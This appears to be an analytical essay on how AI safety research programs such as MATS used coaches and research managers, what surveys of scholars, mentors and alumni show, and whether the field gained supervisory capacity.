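In summer 2023 MATS had five coaches, and 49 of its 60 scholars used them. Rocket and colleagues later explained that the coaches took over some jobs mentors often do, such as brainstorming, setting goals and settling conflicts between scholars. The coaches also did things mentors don't usually do, such as reminding scholars of their commitments and helping them get more out of mentor meetings.

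The coaches did not normally meet the mentors or pass on what scholars had told them. Mentors also helped decide who continued, so this let scholars get help with a problem without hurting their chances of continuing.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, had made the general case for such an arrangement in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (2022). He argued for "air-gapping" the people who support someone from the people who evaluate them, so that the two groups gather information and make decisions separately. An employer or grantmaker wants to know everything relevant about a candidate, including their flaws, while a counsellor needs to hear about flaws in order to help. Someone with a drug problem may not seek help if the counsellor might tell their employer, in which case the employer doesn't learn about the problem and the person doesn't get over it.

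The employer could promise not to hold such information against anyone, but Kidd thought this would be hard to enforce convincingly. An evaluator may be biased without realising it, and some problems do affect how well a person works. Evaluators who make exceptions for people they want to help may also become inconsistent, and they may not know how to help. Kidd concluded that supporters should promise confidentiality and keep that promise, except where sharing information might prevent harm to others.

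He named the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as an example of a confidential service. A commenter replied that this team was not air-gapped, which suggests that the two roles are hard to keep apart even when people agree they should be separate.

### What the coaches could not pass on

Because of confidentiality, a coach who learned that a scholar had spent two weeks stuck on something the mentor could explain in five minutes could only encourage the scholar to mention it. MATS came to think that a strict policy probably left too much useful information unused. Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and scholars would benefit if the staff advising them understood the mentor's goals, especially when these changed during the program.

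Kidd's argument applies most clearly to private difficulties such as depression, which a mentor rarely needs to know about in detail. It hardly applies to a shortage of computing power, which doesn't reflect badly on anyone. Many research problems fall in between. If a scholar is stuck because they don't understand the mathematics, the mentor needs to know to be able to help, but may think less of the scholar.

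In a discussion of the summer program, one reader suggested telling mentors how common various problems were among scholars, without saying who had them. This would protect scholars and make mentors more alert, but it wouldn't help a mentor decide what to do about a particular project.

### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS tested a different arrangement during the autumn 2023 extension. A manager on its London staff held mandatory weekly meetings with each of Ethan Perez's scholars and asked them all the same four questions: how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether there was any news about their computing needs, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The manager then turned the answers into a weekly report for Perez.

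This also let one person see the whole stream. Under Scholar Support, two scholars who shared a mentor could have different coaches, so neither coach would notice that both scholars had the same problem. Henry Sleight, who wrote reports for Perez, thought research management was more valuable than Scholar Support because it reached every scholar in a stream, not just those who came with a problem.

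Suppose a scholar tells the manager that their project is going well but slowly. Asked about bottlenecks, the scholar says each experiment takes two days because the model is so large. Another scholar in the stream has just said the same thing. The manager can ask MATS for more computing power but can't judge whether the experiments need such a large model, so the manager puts that question in the report. Perez reads it before his next meeting with the scholar and suggests trying a smaller model first. Without the report, the scholar might have used the meeting to present results, and Perez might not have learned for weeks that the model's size was slowing the work.

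That example is hypothetical, but mentors described similar cases the following winter. One switched from group meetings to individual ones after the research manager passed on feedback from the scholars. Another said the manager's weekly conversations brought up small problems and dissatisfactions, which the mentor could deal with at the next meeting. The mentor would probably have missed these or noticed them much later.

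Perez said that the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins, and only wished they had started sooner. This is one mentor's view, and a mentor with several scholars probably gets more from such notes than a mentor with one. The pilot led MATS to make research management its main form of support for the winter program, before most of the evidence was available.

### Consent instead of confidentiality

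MATS planned to share information with mentors only if the scholar consented. Sleight let scholars edit his reports before he sent them to Perez. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes, a research manager in London in 2025, lists removing anything sensitive from the notes that mentors receive as part of the job. MATS also kept a separate Community Manager for emotional support and personal conflicts, and continued to isolate that role from evaluation when it thought this appropriate.

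Consent protects scholars less than confidentiality does. A scholar can delete a sentence from a report, but may find it awkward to ask a staff member to keep a problem from the mentor, especially after raising it in a compulsory meeting. The manager also works for MATS, whose executive team decides who continues. Scholar Support had not been completely separate from MATS's leadership either, because its coaches met with them.

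One winter mentor liked having updates from someone else as a check on anything the scholar "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know". These updates are a large part of a research manager's value to a mentor, but Kidd had expected this kind of reporting to discourage people from asking for help. Some scholars clearly trusted their managers. One said the most useful thing was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions. But a scholar who had kept something back from their manager would have little reason to say so in a MATS survey, so the ratings can't show how often this happened.

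### Scholars saw little difference

Scholars rated research management almost exactly as they had rated Scholar Support.

| | Scholar Support, summer 2023: scholars | Research management, winter 2023–24: scholars | Research management, winter 2023–24: mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| NPS | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Median grant equivalent | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
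| Average grant equivalent | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Median productive hours gained | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average productive hours gained | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Length of main program | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Respondents implied by the totals | About 30 | About 56 | About 15 |

The median scholar gained one hour a week in both programs. The median grant equivalent per week was also nearly the same, at $94 in summer and $100 in winter. The average grant equivalent fell by more than half, partly because one summer scholar had answered $40,000. Without that answer, the summer average would still be about $2,450.

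Going by these answers, research managers helped scholars about as much as the coaches had. They may have done slightly better than the comparison suggests, though, because the scholars rating them were a less self-selected group. Only scholars who had chosen to attend a Scholar Support session rated it, whereas MATS gave scholars research management by default. Of the 56 scholars who completed the winter survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. Judging by the totals, the other few also answered the question about money, and they had presumably gained nothing.

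The two services may not have saved scholars time overall. MATS asked scholars how many more productive hours they had because of the meetings, but it's unclear whether the scholars subtracted the time they spent in them. A weekly half-hour meeting would take up half of the median gain.

MATS also asked scholars how much more they had accomplished because of research management, and the median answer was 10%. Rocket and colleagues describe this question as functionally similar to the one about hours, but ten extra hours is only 2.5% of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week. Some scholars may have accomplished more without working longer, for example if a manager persuaded them to drop an unimportant task. Others may have picked a round number.

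The difference greatly affects estimates of how much a manager adds. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, later wrote that scholars on average thought they got 18% more done. For a manager with about six scholars, that adds up to roughly the work of one more scholar. Filan was writing to recruit more managers, but he thought it was "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers could be taken at face value. With the winter median of 10%, the same six scholars would gain 60% of one scholar's work, and with the median of ten hours they would gain only 15%.

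Scholars' experiences varied widely. The median scholar described research management as a small part of the program's value and mentorship as a significant one. One experienced researcher who worked alone did not need a manager to stay on track and thought most of the meetings were a poor use of time. Another scholar wished they'd had a research manager during their PhD. A third realised they were almost constantly short of sleep after their manager kept asking what exactly was slowing them down. A mentor who met this scholar to discuss results might never have found that out.

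### What mentors gained

Only about 15 of the 23 winter mentors seem to have answered the questions about research management, so an NPS of +7 means that the mentors who answered 9 or 10 outnumbered those who answered 6 or below by one. If one mentor in the first group had answered 6 or below instead, the score would have been negative.

The median mentor gained four productive hours over the program. Scholars reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over ten weeks. At that rate, supervising one more scholar would take the combined gains of five typical mentors. The average gain was higher, at 8.9 hours, but still less than half the time one scholar would need.

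This comparison is rough. Another scholar on an existing project might need fewer than 20 hours, because they could join meetings the mentor already held. MATS had also asked about productive hours in general, not supervision hours that mentors avoided. But the figures give little reason to think that research managers allowed the typical mentor to take another scholar.

Rocket and colleagues still expected research management to let mentors supervise more scholars once MATS had more money. That winter, funding limited how many scholars most mentors could take, so saving mentors' time could not have made much difference to the size of the program. In a better-funded program, a mentor who had reached their limit might use the extra hours for another scholar or for their own research.

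Mentors valued research management more than the four-hour figure reflects. Some who reported no extra hours still valued it at more than zero. MATS also asked mentors to rate the time they spent with their research manager on a scale where 5 meant roughly as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and the average was 7.3. All mentors who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, though one wanted to try a different person.

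Their comments suggest that they mainly valued better information and better-prepared scholars. One mentor, who was short of time, said that the manager knew what MATS expected a report to look like and helped the scholar structure it, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. Another said that scholars sometimes arrived with a sensible plan for the rest of the program. The mentor who switched from group to individual meetings may have spent more time with scholars as a result. The extra time could easily be an improvement, but it doesn't help a program train more people.

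### If mentors had done it themselves

Instead of hiring research managers, MATS could have asked mentors to spend the same time helping scholars with these things. In winter it asked scholars how much of the research manager's value their mentor could have provided, and whether the mentor would have been willing. Only 7% thought their mentor probably or certainly would have given them better support than the research manager did, which is about four people if all 56 survey respondents answered.

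All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the value. But 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, while 36% said they probably would have and 7% said they almost certainly would have. These percentages fit 14 respondents, so the 7% was apparently one person.

These answers help explain why mentors gained so few hours. For more than half of the mentors, research management was mostly extra help for their scholars, which saved the mentors little time because they wouldn't have given that help themselves. The other six would probably have done some of the work themselves, so a manager could save them more time.

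The scholars were also guessing about a request that many of them might never have made. Rocket and colleagues point out that scholars can use a service that everyone gets without having to consider how it affects their reputation. A mentor who was willing to help might not have known that help was needed. Research managers could also meet in person with scholars whose mentors worked remotely. These are good reasons to have a separate person for the job, although they apply almost as well to the optional coaches.

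### More valuable when mentors were less available

Scholars found research management more helpful in the April–July 2024 extension than in the main program. MATS said this was largely because mentors were less involved and scholars had to work more independently. MATS had expanded its London team to two full-time staff and offered research management to every scholar by default. Managers met scholars weekly and helped many of them prepare conference papers.

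Many scholars described this support as incredibly helpful. They mentioned emotional support, accountability, better conversations with their mentors, and help setting priorities and refining technical ideas. One said a manager helped him turn "stupid/crackpot ideas" into solid results. But MATS published no ratings that would allow a numerical comparison with the winter. The findings come from the two small surveys of extension scholars and from conversations among staff.

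If managers mattered more because mentors had less time, the higher value doesn't necessarily mean that the managers had improved. A scholar who speaks to a mentor once a month will get more out of any regular conversation about the project. Scholars also needed different things from a manager in the extension, when many had to decide whether their results were good enough for a paper. That decision requires more knowledge of research than setting a weekly goal.

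Some scholars didn't know how to use a research manager, especially junior scholars with little experience of being managed. MATS thought that managers should explain what they offered, give clearer direction and help scholars plan around conference deadlines. Scholars also asked for more proactive contact so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". Sleight had considered reaching everyone the main advantage of research management over Scholar Support, but scholars in the extension still decided how much to use the service.

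### How much research experience does a manager need?

After the winter program, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager (probably six of 15) said the manager could use more research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for summer 2024 and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them.

People who have done the job disagree about how much technical knowledge matters. Holmes, who came to MATS after ten years in financial technology, found that detailed technical knowledge often wasn't necessary. A manager who knows almost nothing about an experiment can still ask the scholar which part matters most, whom to work with and what the scholar is unsure about. But Holmes warned that too much support and too little criticism early on could leave a scholar running uninformative experiments. A manager without technical knowledge may struggle to recognize them.

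Filan and his colleagues Jeffrey Heninger and Avery Griffin took a stricter view. They wrote that being friendly and supportive was not enough, and that a manager needed relevant knowledge and research experience to give useful feedback. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by another MATS research manager, puts the desire to help people first and treats knowledge of AI safety as something a manager can learn.

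Outside MATS, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) was already giving each fellow in its 2023 fellowship both a mentor, who knew the subject, and a research manager, who followed the project and looked for obstacles. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, who worked there, reported that most fellows found technical discussions with their mentors considerably more valuable than those with their managers. For some fellows, though, a manager's knowledge had profoundly shaped the project. Others didn't need it, and some complained that the managers were too junior.

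The expertise a manager needs seems to depend on what the mentor leaves undone. A manager can concentrate on deadlines and working habits if the mentor gives detailed advice every week, but a scholar whose mentor is rarely available may turn to the manager for technical judgement. The more research experience a program requires of its managers, however, the more it will compete for people who could be mentors themselves.

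ERA's figures also show that research management takes a lot of staff time. Each week, a manager spent an hour meeting each fellow, half an hour preparing, and up to three more hours reading drafts, discussing ideas and chatting. Holmes later estimated half an hour for each scholar's weekly meeting and about an hour for the follow-up work.

At Holmes's rate, a manager would spend 45 hours over ten weeks on a mentor's three scholars. If the winter managers worked at a similar rate, that time would have saved a typical mentor four hours and given the three scholars about 30 productive hours in total. This might still be worthwhile, because an experienced mentor's time is much harder to find than a manager's. But a program could hardly justify the expense by the time saved alone. The main reason would have to be that scholars do better research, which the surveys measured only through people's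 own estimates.

### Different jobs with the same title, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, MATS had enough research managers that senior ones led teams of three or four others, according to Filan and his colleagues. Holmes, one of these senior managers, spent less than half the week directly on research management and the rest supervising colleagues, organizing events and working on internal projects such as finding a new office.

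Mentors and managers have also divided their work more sharply, at least in London. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, the same MATS research manager who wrote the advice for newcomers says that a mentor by default meets each participant for half an hour a week and discusses only the research. The manager handles "literally everything else", from career plans and personal conflicts to sleep. The writer prefers the title "research coach", which would also have suited the Scholar Support staff. But the manager also helps MATS track how engaged participants are, so the role is less separate from the organization than a purely confidential service would be.

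The two hours a week that mentors gave in winter 2023–24 covered all communication, including messages, so that figure can't be compared directly with a half-hour meeting. It is unclear from the advice for newcomers whether mentors now spend less time on each person or do more of the work in writing.

Some MATS managers are also closer to the research than the early coaches were. Filan co-authored one of his scholars' papers. MATS says in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager*, that managers may give feedback on papers or join a research team in a supporting role. So one research manager may spend the day talking about career plans while another reviews code.

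Other programs have adopted the role. Pivotal Research looked for several research managers for its winter 2025 fellowship, which covered AI governance and biosecurity as well as technical AI safety. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* is a fellow's account of a program with both mentors and research managers. It describes weekly meetings with the mentor as "absolutely central". The research manager was not an expert on the topic, but could tell when the work seemed to be going off track. The fellow's program also had a separate community health manager, much as MATS did.

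The number of people each manager looks after varies a lot. In 2026, GovAI, which studies AI governance, advertised for someone to manage about ten fellows in Washington and help run the fellowship. On MARS, another program that places newcomers in research teams, one manager covered six groups in winter 2025–26. That manager later wrote *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), which describes a typical job as covering five groups, each with a mentor and three or four mentees. With up to 20 mentees, a manager could not spend an hour and a half a week on each and still have much time for the mentors. Managers can handle that many mentees by working with whole groups, but they presumably learn less about each person.

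The same job title can cover different work. Holmes left MATS for a research management post at the British government's AI Security Institute, where the role is significantly different, according to the advice for newcomers. Ratings from one program are therefore weak evidence of whether a research manager would work equally well in another.

As programs expanded, research managers became scarce too. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, called the shortage a bottleneck in AI safety. The former MARS manager attributes a similar view to Kidd, and suggests that researchers who haven't yet found a permanent job could take the role for about three months. They would see how several mentors work and learn to run a team, but would have to stop their own research while they did so. A program that hired them would get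 managers with research experience, which some of MATS's mentors had wanted, but would soon have to replace them.

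## Whether the field gained supervisory capacity

Research managers saved the typical MATS mentor about four hours in winter 2023–24, too little time to supervise another scholar. The field could also gain capacity if more people became mentors, or if scholars went on to supervise newcomers. MATS recruited many more mentors, but each had fewer scholars on average, and nobody seems to have published a count of the alumni who now supervise others.

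### More mentors, with fewer scholars each

In summer 2023, MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, or 4.0 scholars per mentor. The following winter, it had 63 scholars. Rocket and colleagues mention 20 mentors in their introduction but list 23 by name, which gives 3.2 or 2.7 scholars per mentor. The program grew slightly by adding mentors, and each mentor had fewer scholars on average.

| Program | Applicants | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
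|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2026 | About 2,200 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The same thing happened on a larger scale over the next two years. MATS's applicant page, *Summer 2026*, gives figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors for what was then its largest program. That is twice as many fellows as in summer 2023, but nearly seven times as many mentors.

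The number of scholars per mentor varied widely. One of the 15 summer mentors took nobody because no applicant met their standards, so the other 14 averaged 4.3 scholars. Neel Nanda had ten of the winter scholars, so the other winter mentors averaged 2.8 or 2.4.

Mentors also don't all do the same amount of work. Several of the winter mentors belonged to a group at New York University whose members planned to help with each other's projects. In 2026, fellows could join whole research groups, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where several people may help the same fellow and each counts as a mentor. The ratio of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a mentor in 2026 did less than a third of the work of a mentor in 2023. Total hours of supervision would be a better measure.

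### Was money or mentors' time the limit?

Funding, rather than mentors' choices, limited the number of places in both 2023 programs, so the fall in scholars per mentor from 4.0 to about 3 is weak evidence of whether research managers or peer feedback worked. The fall mostly reflects how MATS divided a nearly fixed number of places among more mentors. The number of places mentors asked for would be better evidence of how much supervision they could provide.

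Even when mentors' time didn't limit the number of places, taking another scholar would have left 95% of winter mentors with less time for their own projects. Funding more places would therefore have brought in some newcomers but reduced the research done by experienced people. The scholars' own research might offset part of that loss. One mentor said that a project on evaluating interpretability methods was getting done only because of MATS.

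Few people were waiting to become mentors, either. MATS had turned away only about two volunteers in summer 2023. Discussing the winter program, Ryan Kidd described how hard it had been to find AI governance mentors. MATS approached seven hand-picked researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again for the winter with little success. Before summer 2024, it approached 25 people, asked them to tell others, and heard from seven more who were interested.

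Kidd called the supply of mentors "clearly a limiting constraint" on a larger move into governance. By then, he said, money was not limiting the plans for summer 2024. He thought governance fellowships elsewhere were already using much of the available talent, and some policy researchers might not want to be associated with a program so closely tied to the Berkeley alignment community.

Whether money or mentors limited the number of scholars depended on the year and the subject. In 2023, more money would have given technical mentors more scholars almost immediately, but it would have done much less for governance, where MATS had hardly any mentors.

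### Time spent choosing scholars

Mentors also spend time choosing their scholars before a program begins. MATS concluded after summer 2023 that some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that better tests could have identified them earlier.

For the winter program, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to assess applicants' programming. MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But two mentors had accepted most of the scholars with lower scores, and one of them had rejected an applicant with a perfect score. A general test evidently couldn't replace the mentor's judgement, though it could save some reading.

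By summer 2026, MATS had moved much of the work of selecting applicants away from mentors. According to an unsigned analysis of the process, a language model removed applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard, then models scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 of the 2,200 applicants then applied to particular mentors. That is about six applicants per mentor, compared with 31 in summer 2023, although applicants could apply to more than one mentor.

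Screening applicants by shared criteria probably saved mentors a lot of time, but it could also exclude scholars they would have wanted. A mentor with an unusual research agenda may look for qualities that the criteria undervalue, and never see the applicants who have them.

### Did MATS add supervision or move it?

Some new mentors at MATS would have supervised people anyway. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored in another program. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers during the MATS winter program. MATS may have given these mentors' scholars better support, but it did not add the mentors to the field.

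Thirteen scholars in the summer program and eight in the winter one said that without MATS they would probably have done research with a mentor elsewhere, though not all of those thirteen would have worked on AI safety. One winter mentor estimated that if they hadn't taken part, about two fewer people would have had this kind of fellowship, though not necessarily their own two scholars, at least one of whom probably had another offer.

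That is a sensible way to count supervised places across the whole field. Adding up the mentors at every program would give too high a total, because it would count some people twice, such as Erik Jenner and Asa Cooper Stickland, who mentored at both SPAR and MATS.

### What alumni of the first four programs reported

The best-known evidence on what happened to scholars comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which MATS published in September 2024. In early to mid-2024, 72 alumni of the first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) answered a survey about their careers.

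Of the 72, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers), and 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where anyone can post without formal peer review.

The respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but people whose careers had gone well may have been more willing to describe them, so the respondents' figure of 78% is probably too high for the whole group.

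The numbers were also small enough for a few responses to change the results. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, meaning they helped make AI more powerful, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. The correction excluded two people who had finished the program too late to count and two others who had answered after the cutoff. Including the late answers would have made the figure 4.1%.

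The larger difficulty is working out what MATS contributed. Most respondents (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but "possibly" is a weak claim. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 program, who were not part of this study, were asked at the start what they would otherwise be doing. Of these, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with one. So perhaps a third would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway.

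A useful comparison group would be the applicants who only just missed a place, whom Rocket and colleagues describe as "generally quite talented". MATS could find out how many of them had entered the field two years later and compare them with the scholars who only just got in. The two groups would still differ a little, but much less than scholars differ from the average applicant.

The alumni study is also one of the few sources on whether new mentors were as useful as experienced ones. MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience, while the most valuable had more of both. This is a reason for caution about the growing number of mentors. Scholars' average ratings of their mentors were steady in winter 2023–24, but these averages could hide a few poor matches.

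### Later figures on alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to the unsigned analysis, respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Its takeaways rank connections and credentials above skills as the main benefits, but they contradict its own counts, in which improved skills had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24, and a reference from a mentor 21. Programs had found providing references the hardest part of a mentor's job to hand over.

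In an announcement for its autumn program, MATS (2026) said it had supported more than 500 researchers. Of the alumni who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. The 80% figure is close to the 78% from 2024, but the announcement doesn't include how many people it is based on or a comparison with similar people who didn't attend. The figure is good evidence that many alumni stay in the field, though it doesn't show how many can supervise.

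### Could a few scholars account for most of the impact?

After the summer 2023 program, a reader of MATS's review argued that the program's best one to three pieces of research and best one to five scholars probably accounted for most of its impact. On that view, potential donors should care much more about whether the research was good and whether the program produced influential people than about participants' average ratings.

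MATS replied that it also found this plausible and wanted to investigate. It had left scholars' research and careers for a separate study because it thought they were difficult to judge until three to 12 months after the program. It expected to have more impact through scholars' later careers than through what they produced in ten weeks or less. Some mentors told scholars to worry less about results and change projects often so that they would develop better judgement.

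The reader agreed that careers mattered more, but thought that good, original work during the program was a decent early sign. The reader added that even this could mislead if a mentor had handed the scholar a ready-made project.

If the reader was right about the few best scholars, satisfaction surveys measure the wrong thing. Sixty scholars could give a program an average of 9 out of 10 whether or not one of them later started an important research organization. Mentors' ratings come closer, but in summer 2023 they were too bunched near the top to identify the best five scholars. MATS reported that for 94% of scholars, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the scholar's research at 7 or more. Another reader objected that people often treat a 7 as neutral. MATS answered that 18% of scholars had received a 10 and 28% a 9. One mentor admitted giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about.

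The winter mentors thought that within a year, 43 of the 56 scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company, and nine could found a new safety research organization. More than two years have passed, so MATS could now compare these predictions with what the scholars did. The comparison would also show whether mentors are good at recognizing exceptional people early.

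One problem with the argument about exceptional scholars is that the most able newcomers are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program can't take full credit for them. Researchers also couldn't learn much by comparing five outstanding scholars with five outstanding people who went elsewhere. MATS was right to look beyond average satisfaction, but the alumni survey mostly reported other averages.

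### Scholars who later supervised others

A few alumni can add a lot of supervision by founding organizations. One respondent to the alumni survey said that the research organization Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder gives newcomers somewhere to work and may hire experienced people to manage them, which can create more supervision than several alumni working alone.

Some mentees went on to mentor or lead research themselves. Jesse Hoogland, for example, went from MATS scholar to MATS mentor. Team Shard, a group that works with the MATS mentor Alex Turner, lists others on its website, including Alex Cloud, who went from mentee to co-mentor in one round and got a job at Anthropic, and Lisa Thiergart, who became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Co-mentoring seems a good first step because a more experienced mentor can teach the new one and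 catch bad advice. But Team Shard publishes these examples to attract applicants, and it doesn't say how many former mentees have never supervised anyone.

Most MATS scholars were probably not ready to supervise straight after the program. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked scholars to rate their own research taste on a scale where 8 meant they could typically find and pursue good directions independently and 10 meant they could lead a research team. Mentors also rated scholars' research taste halfway through the program, giving an average of 7.2. If mentors used the scale as it was described to scholars, the average scholar still needed some help choosing what to work on.

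MATS could count how many of its alumni have become mentors without another survey. It could check its 500 or so alumni against the published mentor lists of MATS, SPAR and similar programs, then ask employers which alumni manage other researchers. If one in ten had supervised someone, that would be about 50 people, half the number of mentors in the summer 2026 program.

### What employers said in 2024 and 2025

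In winter and spring 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and others about the people they needed. The staff began by checking a common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders, which *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) calls "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organizations that needed more people to share leadership, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than new research ideas.

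The staff described three broad types of researcher. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "Connectors" come up with original ideas that link theory and experiment, and "Amplifiers" know enough about the research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects. Safety teams at AI companies and organizations with fewer than 10 staff mainly wanted Iterators. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most.

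In the comments, one of the report's writers said that many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The writer estimated that each manager hired makes room for five to ten Iterators. A commenter said that Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. Employers asked for more Iterators than Amplifiers, but they could not have employed all those Iterators without the managers.

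John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He reported that technical organizations had too few senior people who could supervise, and that even with enough money, each senior person could mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered. Some larger organizations had people available to supervise but couldn't get permission to hire.

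Most organizations dealt with the shortage by choosing people who needed very little supervision. So they were cautious about newcomers, because a bad hire would use up time they couldn't spare. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from someone they trusted. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

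Teichman suggested that mentors give every fellow a structured evaluation covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This could make one mentor's observations useful to many employers. It would also give fellows another reason to hide problems from their mentors.

The two sets of interviews are hard to compare directly. MATS chose whom to interview both times, and Teichman also covered governance and described his results as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, he said MATS had not expressly checked. A reader of the earlier report had pointed out that existing organizations can't say much about the need for founders, and compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Still, employers described much the same problem both times. About 18 months after the 2024 report, Kidd said on the podcast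 *Into AI Safety* that developing Amplifiers was still the easiest opportunity for people trying to help the field grow.

### Did the measures fail, or did demand grow faster?

The measures may not have worked, since employers were still short of supervisors in late 2025 after programs had spent three years trying to make limited supervision serve more researchers. Some evidence supports this. Research managers saved mentors little time, and Refine ended after one cohort. MATS expanded mainly by finding more mentors, even though peer feedback and research management were supposed to make that less necessary.

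But demand grew as well. In winter 2023–24, MATS put the number of technical researchers in the field at about 500, up from the rough figure of 200 for 2021 or 2022. In 2026, *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field, and concluded that the call for more people had been answered. Most of those 18 had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews don't show how many others there were. Some with management experience might become supervisors fairly quickly, but they would first need to learn the research.

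MATS's numbers don't fit the second explanation well. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, applications rose almost fivefold and the number of mentors nearly sevenfold, so there were fewer applicants per mentor in 2026 than in 2023. This may overstate the improvement, because mentors in 2026 were more likely to share the work and many were presumably still advising fellows from earlier programs.

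Employers also have to supervise researchers for longer than training programs do. A MATS mentor can keep another job while helping a scholar for two hours a week over ten weeks, but whoever employs the scholar afterward needs somebody to supervise them for years. Every successful program therefore adds to the demand for senior staff before its graduates have enough experience to meet it. Scholars from summer 2022 had been in the field for little more than three years at the time of Teichman's interviews.

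The shortage in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the measures failed. Faster growth in demand seems to explain most of it better, particularly in organizations that had money to hire. But the same explanation could fit a shortage of any size in any year. A count of how many alumni were supervising three, four and five years after their program would help test it. If that number stayed low, the field would have trained many researchers without gaining many supervisors.

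### AI and the need for junior researchers

Teichman's interviewees also expected AI to change whom they needed. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and were moving towards AI agents that could build whole software features. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code and could tell the agent how to improve it. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later.

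Automation could raise the standard a newcomer has to meet. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research questions, judge results and direct AI systems. A majority of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, though few had wanted to hire them in 2024. These are forecasts, and the 2024 interviewees had not agreed about future needs.

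Coding agents could either reduce or increase the need for supervision. A team that hires fewer juniors needs fewer people to manage them, but a junior who can produce a week's worth of code in an afternoon may give a senior colleague much more to check. The experienced engineers who now catch an agent's mistakes mostly learned how by writing and fixing code themselves. If organizations stop hiring people to do that work, training programs will have to teach the same judgement some other way, or the field will have fewer people to promote when it next needs supervisors.
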